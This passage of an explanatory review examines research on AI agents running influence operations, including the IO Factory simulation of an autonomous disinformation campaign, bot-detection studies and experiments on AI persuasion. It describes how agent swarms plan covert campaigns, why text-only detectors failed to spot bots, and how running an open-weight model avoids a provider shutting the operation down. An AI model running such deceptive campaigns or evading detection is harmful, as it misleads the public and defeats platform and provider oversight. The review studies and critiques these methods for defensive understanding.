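Olejnik writes that such models sustain a consistent style "across threads and over time", and suggests that platforms could look for suspiciously consistent accounts. The experiment supports only the claim about consistency across threads. Each reply was a one-off, so the experiment didn't test whether a persona stays consistent from day to day or through a long argument, and Olejnik lists longer exchanges as untested. The experiment also didn't compare the personas with people. People with strong political views can be very consistent too, and without knowing how consistent they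 are, we can't tell whether the personas were unusually so.

### Consistent personas can still be alike

Persona fidelity measures how well a reply fits its persona label. A campaign meant to look like a crowd would also need personas that differ from each other, and fidelity scores don't measure that. A hundred personas could each score 4 out of 5 and still give much the same answers.

Other research suggests that this is a real risk. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes "persona collapse", in which a model is given many personas that should behave differently but don't. Further training aimed at personas did not undo it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found something similar in simulated opinion surveys. When researchers asked GPT-4 what a man would think about abortion, its answers were highly uniform.

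Both problems may depend partly on how much detail the personas contain. In the survey research, replacing "a man" with more specific subgroups produced much more varied answers to some questions. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which studied creative tasks, found that personas that differed more from one another went with responses that differed more. Variety would then depend largely on whoever designs the personas. A person designed them in Olejnik's experiment, so the eight distinct voices are better evidence that models can follow a description than that agents would come up with a convincing crowd by themselves.

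Olejnik's paper has less data on wording. It defines two measures of repetition, one that counts distinct two-word sequences and one that compares each reply with the persona's other replies, but reports results for neither. It instead gives the share of distinct words, which was between 0.22 and 0.29 for every model. That share is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because it falls with more text, as common words recur, and rises when the topics differ, as these 180 did.

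### Whether the accounts look real

A campaign's accounts could differ from each other and still look nothing like real people's accounts. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, simulated a quarrel between fans and critics of the winner of a fictitious song contest. They wrote 169 personas by hand and had a model generate the rest, producing 45,745 accounts and 77,037 posts. They compared the posts with statistics from about 200 million X accounts, which they had classified as human or bot.

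| Average per post | Simulated bots | Real bots | Real humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |

The simulated bots wrote about themselves more, used about four times as many hashtags as people, and expressed almost no emotion. Ng and Carley think that posts with so little emotion would spread poorly. More detailed instructions narrowed the emotional gap but did not close it, raising positive words to about 0.5 per post at best.

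This comparison probably exaggerates how artificial model-written posts are. Ng and Carley used a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, with its randomness set to zero, which suppresses variety, and their instructions asked for hashtags. The software that counted emotion words may also have missed some, because it found only 0.003 positive words per post, or about one in every 330 posts, which is hard to believe of a singer's fans.

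Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *BotSim*. They placed 1,000 bots running on GPT-4o-mini among recorded activity from 1,907 real Reddit accounts in six news forums, and assigned the bots to spread disinformation about three major news topics. They then tested whether eleven existing detection methods could tell the bots from the people. A method that used only the text was right 50.8% of the time. Labelling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time, so the text was no use to this detector. The same method had scored 89.3% on an older collection of Twitter bots.

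That detector dates from 2019, and a newer one did somewhat better. GPT-4 Turbo, judging accounts by their text, was right 39% of the time with no examples and 71% of the time with five. The most successful method, at 89.9%, also used the network of who had replied to whom. But Qiao and colleagues point out that part of its success comes from the set-up. The human activity was a recording, so no person replied to a bot, and a detector could learn to spot accounts that people never answered.

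The results of Qiao and colleagues and of Orlando and colleagues are compatible, because Qiao and colleagues' detectors classified accounts one at a time, while Orlando and colleagues compared accounts with each other. A bot's posts can read like a person's individually and still look very uniform beside other bots' posts. This could easily be true of a whole campaign, and a moderator reading one account at a time would then miss the uniformity that a comparison across accounts would reveal.

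### Arguments and timing

None of these studies counted how many different arguments the agents made. Orlando and colleagues' similarity scores come closest, but an embedding can't distinguish ten reasons to support a candidate from one reason phrased ten ways. During a group discussion, one operator proposed that each member highlight "a different aspect of the narrative" to reduce redundancy. Orlando and colleagues don't report whether the operators followed this advice, and similarity was highest in the condition with group discussions.

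The agents' arguments may vary less than their wording. The models in *Artificial Hivemind* rephrased more readily than they came up with new ideas. In IO Factory, the simulated campaign by Olejnik and colleagues, operators work from shared narratives that include a core message and templates for posts. The campaign can proceed once a single narrative is ready.

Olejnik and colleagues report no measure of text similarity. They remark that, in preliminary runs with Gemma, Qwen and GLM, the specificity of the narratives and the resulting content may vary between models. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik adds that GLM-5.2 produced "some intriguing variation in narrative specificity and information content". Neither source gives figures or examples, so these are impressions worth following up. They also concern differences between campaigns, whereas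 a swarm would need differences between accounts within one campaign.

In the IO Factory paper, Olejnik and colleagues report a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000 for every run of both main campaigns. They don't define the score, so it can't be used to conclude that the operators posted the same text or posted at the same time. They list it among the measures of reach and circulation, which they call platform diagnostics. The score may be constant because it has reached its maximum, or because the software allows operators to publish only during certain phases of the campaign.

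These simulations are least able to test variety in timing, because the software largely controls when agents act. Orlando and colleagues' agents acted in rounds, and a random draw may have determined whether they acted at all. In IO Factory, a controller selects which agents act at each step, partly from an activity schedule. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) has realistic posting times, but its engine generates them by imitating human patterns, so they provide no evidence that agents would work out for themselves when to post.

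Researchers have measured how similar operators' messages are and how well individual personas match their descriptions, but they did not compare either result with people doing the same task. Their measurements of wording are too limited to support a conclusion. The claim that a swarm of agents would also vary its arguments and timing is still a prediction.

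## A whole campaign run by agents without step-by-step direction

In IO Factory, a working paper that Olejnik and colleagues released in August 2026, agents study the audience and come up with the campaign's message, which the operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation never had to do. The agents also plan the campaign, run it, check the results and revise their approach, and nobody approves individual posts. Olejnik calls this the first fully autonomous information operation. Whether that description is fair depends on which decisions the agents made and which ones people had already built into the software.

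### Manager, operators and simulated users

IO Factory has three kinds of actor. The *manager* is an agent that directs the campaign but never posts. It receives progress reports, which include the narratives in use and recent measurements, and sends private guidance to the operators. The *operators* are the campaign's public accounts. Each has a persona and sees only a small part of the platform. The *simulated users* also post and comment, and each has a score from 0 to 10 for every opinion under study, such as trust in public institutions.

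The manager has a larger role than the agent that tallied tactics in Orlando and colleagues' group discussions, because it assesses how the campaign is going and suggests changes. It still can't post through an operator, since each operator reads the guidance and then chooses its own action.

The researchers ran two main campaigns, one to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to reduce trust in public institutions. Olejnik explains that these topics come from documented influence operations, and that the campaigns tested whether the same system could pursue several changes at once and push opinion in either direction.

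### From a proposed comment to a recorded exposure

At each step of the campaign about eating insects, a program called the run controller selects which accounts can act, using an activity schedule and the campaign's current phase. When it selects an operator, that operator receives some recent posts from accounts it follows, and perhaps search results or trending topics. It also receives its persona, the manager's guidance and a list of permitted actions. One call to the language model picks a single action, such as commenting on a post about food prices, and a second call writes the comment.

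The controller checks the proposed comment against the account's permissions, the rules of the current phase, what the operator can see on the platform, and any other constraints of the study. If the comment passes, the software adds it to the platform and to the record of the run.

The feed rules then determine which simulated users, if any, see the comment. When a user sees it, the software records the exposure. A model judge may then rate the comment on qualities such as relevance and persuasiveness, and a fixed formula turns those ratings into a change, possibly zero, in the user's opinion score.

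Keeping these stages separate stops researchers from mistaking a large volume of posts for influence. It also provides a much better record than the 2016 Twitter data did. A researcher can start with a change in one user's score and trace it back to the comment, the account that wrote it and the guidance behind it.

### Ten phases and what ends them

The run controller also moves the campaign through ten phases, which Olejnik and colleagues based on earlier staged models of influence operations and cyberattacks. Other researchers could replace these phases with a different sequence.

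| Phase | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operators study the simulated population and publish nothing | The software marks the work complete |
| Narrative design | The manager and operators draft narratives in private | At least one narrative is ready |
| Infrastructure | Operators establish their accounts through non-campaign activity | The software marks the accounts as in place |
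| Content production | Operators publish the first campaign material | The campaign has produced enough content |
| Laundering | Operators relay existing material through other accounts | Enough relays; skipped if the run has no accounts for this |
| Integration | Operators join simulated users' conversations | The campaign has reached enough users |
| Amplification | Operators use their full range of public actions | A minimum number of steps |
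| Absorption | Operators step back while users may still encounter the material | A minimum number of steps |
| Adaptation | The manager reviews progress and may revise its guidance | The goal is met, the campaign returns to an earlier phase, or it has used up its permitted loops |
| Evaluation | The software produces final records; operators publish no campaign material | End of the run |

Every phase except the last has a minimum length, after which the controller checks whether the campaign has met the condition for moving on. These phases can also have a maximum length, at which point the controller moves the campaign forward even if it hasn't met the condition.

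Suppose, using invented numbers, that integration had a minimum of 5 steps, a maximum of 20 and a target of reaching 30% of users. A campaign that reached 30% at step 3 would stay in integration until step 5, and one stuck at 10% would still move on at step 20.

Reaching the end therefore isn't much of an achievement for the agents. A campaign could miss its targets and still arrive at evaluation, and the baseline runs went through the same ten phases with no manager or operators. To judge the agents, we need to know what they did within the phases and how often the controller had to push them forward. The published results don't include how often that happened.

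Only the adaptation phase can change the order of events. After the manager's review, the campaign can return to an earlier phase and try again, up to a set number of times.

### OASIS, the simulator underneath

IO Factory doesn't simulate the social network from scratch. It runs on OASIS, an open-source simulator that can imitate X or Reddit with up to a million agents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe its five parts:

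- a database of users, posts and relationships;
- a recommender system that selects posts for each agent;
- the agents, which have a memory and 21 possible actions, including doing nothing;
- a clock that determines when each agent becomes active;
- a system that spreads the calls to the language model across many processors.

In its imitation of X, the recommender combines popular posts from accounts an agent follows with posts by strangers that match the agent's interests. It also considers how recent a stranger's post is and how many followers its author has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running a million agents is feasible partly because not every agent is active all the time and not every action needs a call to a language model.

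Yang and colleagues tested OASIS by trying to reproduce patterns from research on real platforms. The simulated rumours spread broadly like real ones, but the agents were more likely than people to follow the crowd.

OASIS was designed to study ordinary social media users, and it needs additions before it can simulate a campaign. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of agents that collude, notes that the standard version doesn't support coordinated action and that its agents learn little from feedback. The researchers added shared communication channels and a group memory. IO Factory adds the manager, the phases and the system for recording exposures and opinions.

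### Why steps are not days

In OASIS, one step represents three minutes, so 480 steps make a day. Each agent has a separate probability of being active for each hour of the day, so the simulation can imitate people who post at lunchtime or late at night.

That conversion doesn't work for IO Factory, which counts its own steps and takes only post timestamps from OASIS. An IO Factory step is a round in which some accounts act and the software records what happened. The number of steps in a campaign depends on the minimum and maximum the researchers set and on how quickly the campaign met its targets. A longer run would give the agents more turns but wouldn't necessarily represent a longer campaign.

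Olejnik and colleagues plot their results against these steps, so we can't compare the campaign's length with the years the Internet Research Agency spent on Twitter. IO Factory's operators keep their personas throughout a run, as members of a swarm would, but that is weak evidence that an account would remain convincing to people who had known it for months.

### A thousand operators and ten thousand users

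Olejnik and colleagues ran each of the two main campaigns 13 times. They paired each run with a baseline that had the same 10,000 simulated users but no campaign, making 52 runs in total. Each campaign run added 1,000 operators, so about one account in eleven belonged to the campaign, compared with one in five in Orlando and colleagues' simulations.

By the end of a campaign, about 49% of simulated users had some recorded interaction with an operator. The figure was the same for both campaigns to a tenth of a percentage point, and it barely varied between runs. The campaigns had different topics and pushed opinion in different directions, so we might expect at least a small difference if the agents' choices had much effect on reach. More likely, the follower network and the feed rules mostly determined how many users the operators could reach.

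A larger run, with 100,000 simulated users and 10,000 operators, was meant to show that the software could handle a campaign of that size. Only the smaller runs provide evidence of opinion change relative to a baseline, though Olejnik describes the larger run's results as consistent with theirs.

The main runs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors. The system used a language model to draft narratives, choose actions, write posts, assess the campaign's progress and judge how persuasive the posts were.

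Using an open-weight model removes one possible point of detection. In King's College London's *AI propaganda factories from state actors to individual micro actors*, Olejnik had argued that company-hosted models suit covert campaigns poorly because the company's security staff can notice the misuse and shut the operation down. When a campaign runs its own copy of a model, no provider can do this. If the demonstration had used a hosted model, it would not have shown whether the provider would have stopped it.

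The researchers also tried other open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2. Olejnik concludes that IO Factory "works across model families", but the paper cautions that although the software can run with different models, the results don't establish that agents would behave the same way with each.

### Who decided what

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which opinions to change, and in which direction | The researchers |
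| The phases, their order and the conditions for moving on | The researchers |
| Which actions each kind of account could take | The researchers |
| Which accounts acted at each step | The run controller, following the researchers' settings |
| The campaign's narratives | The manager and operators |
| Guidance to the operators, and revisions to it | The manager |
| Individual posts, comments and shares | The operators |
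| When to stop | The manager could close the campaign, within limits set by the researchers |

Olejnik acknowledges that the researchers set the target, the direction and the "operating boundaries" before each run, and that the agents then chose the individual actions. The argument for calling this autonomous is that the agents handled the whole cycle of observing, acting, measuring and adjusting, and that real influence operations also start with a goal set from above.

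IO Factory's agents did the work of staff at the Internet Research Agency, a real troll farm, and a good part of their supervisors' work. The agency's staff didn't decide which candidate to support, or even what to conclude about the day's news. IO Factory's agents wrote the narratives as well as the posts, and the manager checked what was working. The campaign was "fully autonomous" if that means nobody intervenes between its start and its end.

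It fits less well if autonomy is the share of the campaign's decisions that agents made. The researchers had built the order of the campaign into its phases, so the agents never had to work out that they should establish their accounts before publishing, or decide when to stop producing new material and start amplifying what they had. An operator with a good reason to publish early couldn't have done so. People running a real campaign have to make these judgements themselves, often with poor information, and campaigns can fail because they get them wrong.

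The validation step keeps the experiment orderly, but it also makes it harder to tell how well the agents would do alone, because it catches their mistakes before they have consequences. Olejnik and colleagues don't report how many proposals the controller rejected. If it rejected one in a thousand, the agents could probably have managed without the check, but if it rejected one in three, the software was supervising them quite closely.

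The manager also had an advantage that no real campaign has, because IO Factory stores every simulated user's opinions as numbers and the campaign could use measurements of how far those numbers had moved. The Internet Research Agency's managers had page views and clicks. To find out whether anyone had changed their mind, they would have needed something like a survey, and even then it would have been hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of other news.

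It is unclear whether the manager made good use of this information. Most of the movement in opinion occurred during content production in the campaign about Russia and insects, and during amplification in the campaign against public institutions, with content production second. A campaign goes through both phases before its first formal review, although it can return to them afterwards. The results don't include how often the manager revised its guidance or sent a campaign back. The baselines had neither a manager nor operators, so comparing against them can't separate the manager's effect from that of a thousand accounts posting about the same topic. A run with operators but no manager would have helped to separate the two.

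### Whether it was the first

The claim that this was the first such operation comes from Olejnik's own announcement, which also appeared in the TechLetters newsletter as *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*. The claim does not appear in the paper's abstract, which describes IO Factory as a research framework for simulating campaigns and tracing how they work.

An earlier candidate is CounterCloud, which Banias (2023) described in a conference talk, *Hacking Reality*, as "totally autonomous AI-generated disinformation". CounterCloud collected news articles and tweets, decided which were worth answering, and wrote articles and tweets in response. It credited the articles to journalists it had invented. According to its developer, it ran for three days without human intervention.

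CounterCloud was a much narrower system, though. A person gave it positions to promote or oppose and a list of sources to follow. Its website was behind a password and its tweets never reached Twitter, so it had no audience, even a simulated one, and no results to learn from.

CounterCloud chose what to respond to and produced the content by itself three years earlier. Olejnik has a better case for being first if an autonomous operation must also plan a campaign, track its effect on an audience and adjust. The announcement limits the claim to "controlled conditions", so it doesn't cover the agent-run campaigns that investigators reported on live platforms in 2026.

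### Missing comparisons

The baseline runs show what would have happened with no campaign, but not whether a campaign needed agents. To test that, Olejnik and colleagues could have given the same 1,000 accounts to scripted bots that repeated a few fixed messages on a schedule. If the follower network and feed rules largely determined reach, the bots might have reached about as many users, and the agents' advantage would then depend on whether their posts were more persuasive. This comparison would let us start to measure how much the planning and adaptation contributed.

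The researchers also did not compare the agents with people. Hiring a thousand people to run a fake campaign would be very expensive, but ten people could run ten accounts on the same simulated platform, with the same goal and permitted actions. The agents' main supposed advantage is that they can do a troll farm's work without its staff, but so far nobody has used IO Factory to check whether they do that work as well as people would.

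The campaign also ran unopposed, with no moderators to remove coordinated accounts and no rival campaign to argue the other side. Olejnik and colleagues list moderation, counter-campaigns and inoculation (warning people about manipulation before they encounter it) as future work. The software is well suited to such tests because researchers can run the same population with and without a defence. For example, they could delete a third of the operators halfway through a campaign and see whether the manager changed its guidance and whether the change helped.

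## What changes of opinion in simulated users mean

In both of IO Factory's main campaigns, simulated users' average scores on the 0 to 10 opinion scale moved towards the target. The agents may have written convincing posts, or the software may just raise or lower a user's score whenever a suitable post appears in their feed. Following a single post through the calculation helps show which explanation is right.

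### How one post changes a score

When a simulated user encounters a post, the model judge compares it with a written definition of the opinion under study. The definition of trust in public institutions, for example, has a high end, where institutions are competent, fair and acting in the public interest, and a low end, where they are corrupt, incompetent or abusive. The judge rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in that reading. Olejnik and colleagues then use a fixed formula to calculate the change in the user's score:

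Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

- *p* is judged persuasiveness, or how convincing the model judge finds the post.
- *τ* (tau) is how much this user trusts the source of the post.
- *u* is a personal weight, which makes some users easier to move than others.
- *r* is a repetition weight, which shrinks when the user sees the same post again.
- *λ* (lambda) is the update rate, a setting that scales every change to a particular opinion.
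- *d* is the direction in which the post pushes the opinion.
- *γ* (gamma) is the judge's confidence.

The software adds Δ to the old score and keeps the result between 0 and 10.

Suppose that a post praising cricket flour reaches a user whose support for eating insects is 4. With the invented values p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.2, d = 1 and γ = 0.9, the change is

0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.054

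and the user's score rises to 4.054. Because the factors multiply, a zero anywhere stops the change. A user with no trust in the source would stay at 4 however persuasive the post was.

If the same user sees the same post again, the repetition weight becomes

r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ)

where *n* is the number of times the user has already seen it, ρ (rho) is a decay factor and ρ_min is a floor. With ρ = 0.5 and a floor of 0.2, the second viewing adds 0.027 and the third adds 0.0135. From the fourth viewing onwards the floor applies, and each one adds 0.0108.

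The rule counts exposures to each item of content separately, so a reworded post has the full effect of a new one. In this example, seeing one post ten times would raise the score by 0.17, and seeing ten rewordings would raise it by 0.54. A campaign can therefore raise the score more by rephrasing a single argument, which language models do easily, than by repeating the same post.

### Directional lift

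Directional lift is the extra movement in a campaign run compared with its matched baseline, so it leaves out any drift that would have happened anyway:

lift = q × [(change with the campaign) − (change without it)]

Here *q* is 1 if the campaign wants to raise the score and −1 if it wants to lower it. Suppose a campaign wants to lower trust in institutions, and average trust falls from 6.0 to 5.5 with the campaign and from 6.0 to 5.9 without it. The changes are −0.5 and −0.1, so the lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.1) = 0.4. A positive lift always means extra movement in the direction the campaign wanted.

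### The results

These are averages over 13 matched pairs of runs for each campaign. The first two columns come from the same campaign.

| | Support for eating insects | Trust in Russia | Lower trust in public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional lift, on the 0 to 10 scale | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.336 |
| Exposures that the judge assessed | about 495,000 | about 495,000 | about 597,000 |
| Share of those that changed a score | 29.3% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
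| Share of simulated users' own posts on the topic at the end | 1.0% | 2.9% | 42.6% |

All three lifts are statistically significant. Olejnik and colleagues counted each pair of runs as one observation, which avoids the problem of overlapping pairs in Orlando and colleagues' tests. The campaign run must have finished ahead of its baseline in practically every pair to give a result this clear from only 13 pairs. The simulator therefore gives consistent results, but repeated runs can't show whether real people would respond the same way.

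The lifts are small, at 1.3% of the scale's range for the first two opinions and 3.4% for the third. But these are averages over all the simulated users, and some users probably moved much further. About half had no recorded interaction with an operator, and in the campaign against institutions, the spread of opinions rose from 3.87 in the baselines to 4.71 in the campaign runs.

The simulated operation used one operator for every ten simulated users to reach the other half, about 49%. At that ratio, an operation would need 3.2 million accounts to match the Internet Research Agency's estimated Twitter audience of 32 million. Even the largest IO Factory run used the same ratio, so the results don't show how quickly reach would fall with fewer operators.

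The 90.4% in the table counts every exposure where the user's score changed at all, so it doesn't mean that nine posts in ten were persuasive. The other campaign had two topics, Russia and eating insects. A post about one would normally not affect a user's opinion of the other, so neither topic could easily have reached 90%. Public institutions are also a much broader subject than edible insects, and simulated users wrote about them a great deal. Olejnik and colleagues didn't track topics in the baseline runs, so it isn't clear how much of that discussion the campaign started.

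How often simulated users posted about a topic was also a poor guide to how much their opinions changed. They posted about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects, yet the lifts in opinion on the two topics were almost identical. Hashtag use in Orlando and colleagues' simulation may likewise be a poor guide to opinion change.

### What follows from the rule itself

Some of this movement was bound to happen. A simulated user's score moves towards the target whenever a relevant post argues in that direction, the judge finds it at all persuasive, and the user has some trust in its source. The user has no way to reject such a post.

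The formula leaves out several other things that people do. As long as trust can't be negative, the post alone determines which way an opinion moves, so a post supporting an idea can't annoy an opponent into opposing it more strongly. The user's current opinion matters only at the ends of the scale, so a committed opponent and an undecided user with the same trust and personal weight would move by the same amount. The formula also has no term for forgetting, so a change lasts until another post reverses it.

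The size of the lift also depends on the simulation's settings. Doubling λ would double the effect of every post, except where an opinion reaches the limit of 0 or 10. Each opinion has its own λ, so the larger lift for institutions doesn't show that trust in institutions is easier to damage than trust in Russia is to build.

A further problem is that, during narrative design, the agents draft their messages from the same definition of the target opinion that the judge later uses to mark posts. This is a bit like letting students write an essay from the marking scheme. The same model, Gemma 4 31B, also appears to have written the posts and rated how persuasive they were.

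The experiment could still have failed. The lift would have been smaller if the agents had wandered off topic, written posts that favoured the wrong side, proposed actions that the software rejected, or posted where hardly anyone would see them. A positive lift shows that the agents produced material that a model judge recognised as supporting the target, and that this material reached simulated users. Writing on topic is fairly easy for a current model with clear instructions. Getting the posts seen is harder, but the network and the large number of operators probably accounted for much of their reach.

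Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness" and that the judge's scores are not ground truth. They recommend checking the scores against human ratings and testing how much they depend on the instructions and the choice of model.

### Whether a model can judge what persuades people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) makes that kind of comparison with data from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from Olejnik's persona experiment, where posters publicly mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, each playing the poster, then read the replies separately and judged whether each one would change the poster's mind.

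The models were only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Models also made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 missed about 62% of the replies that had changed a mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that hadn't. If IO Factory's judge varied this much between models, swapping the model could change the measured lift considerably even if the campaign's posts stayed the same. When the models judged as outside observers, which is closer to what IO Factory's judge does, all eight became less likely to accept a reply.

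Some of the disagreement was systematic. People were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in something new, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If a campaign adjusts to its own measurements, as IO Factory's can, its agents could get higher scores from the judge without getting any better at persuading people.

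However, even an excellent judge would get many of these labels wrong, because each label records one person's reaction, and a reply may have failed because the poster never read it properly.

Two other studies got better results with model judges. In a test with 288 participants, the model judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed with the majority of human raters on argument quality 72% of the time. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) used real online debates in which participants had marked a change of view, and found that its judge's scores tracked those changes well.

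These results don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues. A model may be good at recognising which of two arguments most people would call better, but bad at predicting whether either would change a particular person's mind. A judge that reads a whole debate may also have more information than one that reads a single reply. IO Factory requires something harder than either task, because the formula turns the judge's rating into an amount of opinion change, which could be wrong even if the judge ranked the posts in the right order.

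### Whether simulated users behave like people

The doubts about judges are part of a wider problem with simulated populations. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. Some researchers had asked a language model to do the checking, which Larooij and Törnberg criticise as circular.

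Their standard is "operational validity", which means a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They ask for tests that match that purpose, evidence from human data, and results that hold up over several runs and settings. IO Factory does reasonably well if its purpose is to run campaigns and record every step, since that doesn't require a realistic audience. For estimating how many people a campaign would persuade, it has repeated runs but no human data to compare them with.

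*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of human data that most simulations lack. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked for their views again. They also created a simulated version of each participant, with the same personal details and initial opinions, and gave it the same comments.

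Starting from the participants' real opinions, five of the six main models showed no overall lean. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which Orlando and colleagues used for their agents. It also made the largest errors, missing people's final answers by an average of 0.90 steps on a five-step scale. In an additional test, Gemma 4 31B, the model used in IO Factory's main runs, missed by 0.69, close to the best result of 0.64.

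Those errors may make the models look better than they are, because the models were given each person's starting opinion and people often didn't change their answers. When the models had to predict the starting opinions too, all six failed to reproduce the final ones. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift". Each round of a long simulation starts from the opinions the previous round produced, so small errors can accumulate until the population no longer resembles the people it began with.

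The models' opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to people's rankings. Participants disagreed with each other a lot, so there was little common ranking to predict. The models were much more uniform, which is itself a problem if they are supposed to represent a varied public.

In a similar comparison, simulated people were also too ready to follow those around them. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 people who rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. It measured the correlation between people's revisions and the gap between their own view and the average view they saw. This was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, although the difference wasn't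 always significant. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.34 for Gemma 3 27B, an earlier relative of IO Factory's model.

If a simulation lets models decide when simulated users change their minds, these tendencies would probably make a campaign look more effective than it would be with people. IO Factory avoids part of the problem because it uses a formula to change the users' scores instead of leaving that to the models. But the models still write the posts that other users read. The formula also replaces a bias that researchers can measure with assumptions that nobody has yet compared with human data.

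The wording of agents' instructions can change a simulation's result as much as replacing people with models does. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 25 people or 25 agents passed around and revised statements about whether red meat causes disease. On a measure of how divided opinions were at the end, the group of people scored 0.45 and the groups of agents averaged 0.36. When the researchers told agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, the average rose to 0.57. The experiment with people ran only once, so its score may not be typical, but the change of wording clearly had a large effect on the agents.

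### What AI does to real opinions

AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the more persuasive models, shifted ratings by almost 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

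Some participants instead read a single 200-word message written by AI, which is closer to what happens on a social network. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, so the messages alone must have moved people by roughly 7 points. That is still a substantial effect for a piece of text, but these participants were in a study and had the message in front of them, with no other posts competing for their attention.

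Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, which added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more. The small effect of personal information also weakens Schroeder and colleagues' expectation that agents in AI swarms will gain influence by tailoring their appeals to each community. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, though the people running an influence operation might not mind.

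A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why the conversations are persuasive. It compared AI systems with people who included world champion debaters. In the first study, AI out-persuaded the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

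When the researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This makes the results harder to apply to a feed, where posts and comments are often short and readers can scroll past them. An agent could still write far more posts than a person, but it would have to get people to read them.

Changes of opinion also fade, which IO Factory's formula doesn't allow for. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

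*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into getting people to engage with a message and then changing their minds. In an experiment with 5,198 participants, a chatbot arguing for immigration was about as effective as human persuasion, both immediately and five weeks later. If that holds more widely, the main advantage of AI for a campaign would be a lower cost per conversation, and the campaign would still need to get people into those conversations.

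### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The most informative test of that first step came in November 2026, in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and do the other things people expect from a commercial assistant, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified version, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

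The hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

Getting the message to people was much of the difficulty. Participants had at least ten conversations a week, which the researchers paid them for, but after five weeks only a third of the target group had seen any mention of a basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. Even if the entire effect came from those people, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, so low exposure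 can't fully explain why the effect was small. The arguments they saw were also brief and infrequent, because the chatbot had to avoid arousing suspicion.

This is closer to a covert campaign than an ordinary persuasion experiment is. However, a chatbot has to wait for a suitable opening, whereas an account on a social network can post about anything. The chatbot also had an advantage over a stranger's post in a crowded feed, because participants had spent a month getting used to it and had come to trust it slightly more. The result makes it hard to assume that an effect from a nine-minute conversation would survive in everyday use, but it doesn't measure what a network of fake accounts could do.

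It also involved only one voice, so it couldn't test the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear from a swarm. People do respond to apparent agreement, since participants in Proma and colleagues' study tended to move towards the views they saw around them. IO Factory does use many personas, but its formula handles each post separately and has no term for how many different accounts seem to agree, so a hundred personas making the same point count only as a hundred posts.

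## Longer runs on purpose-built networks and the people behind the bots

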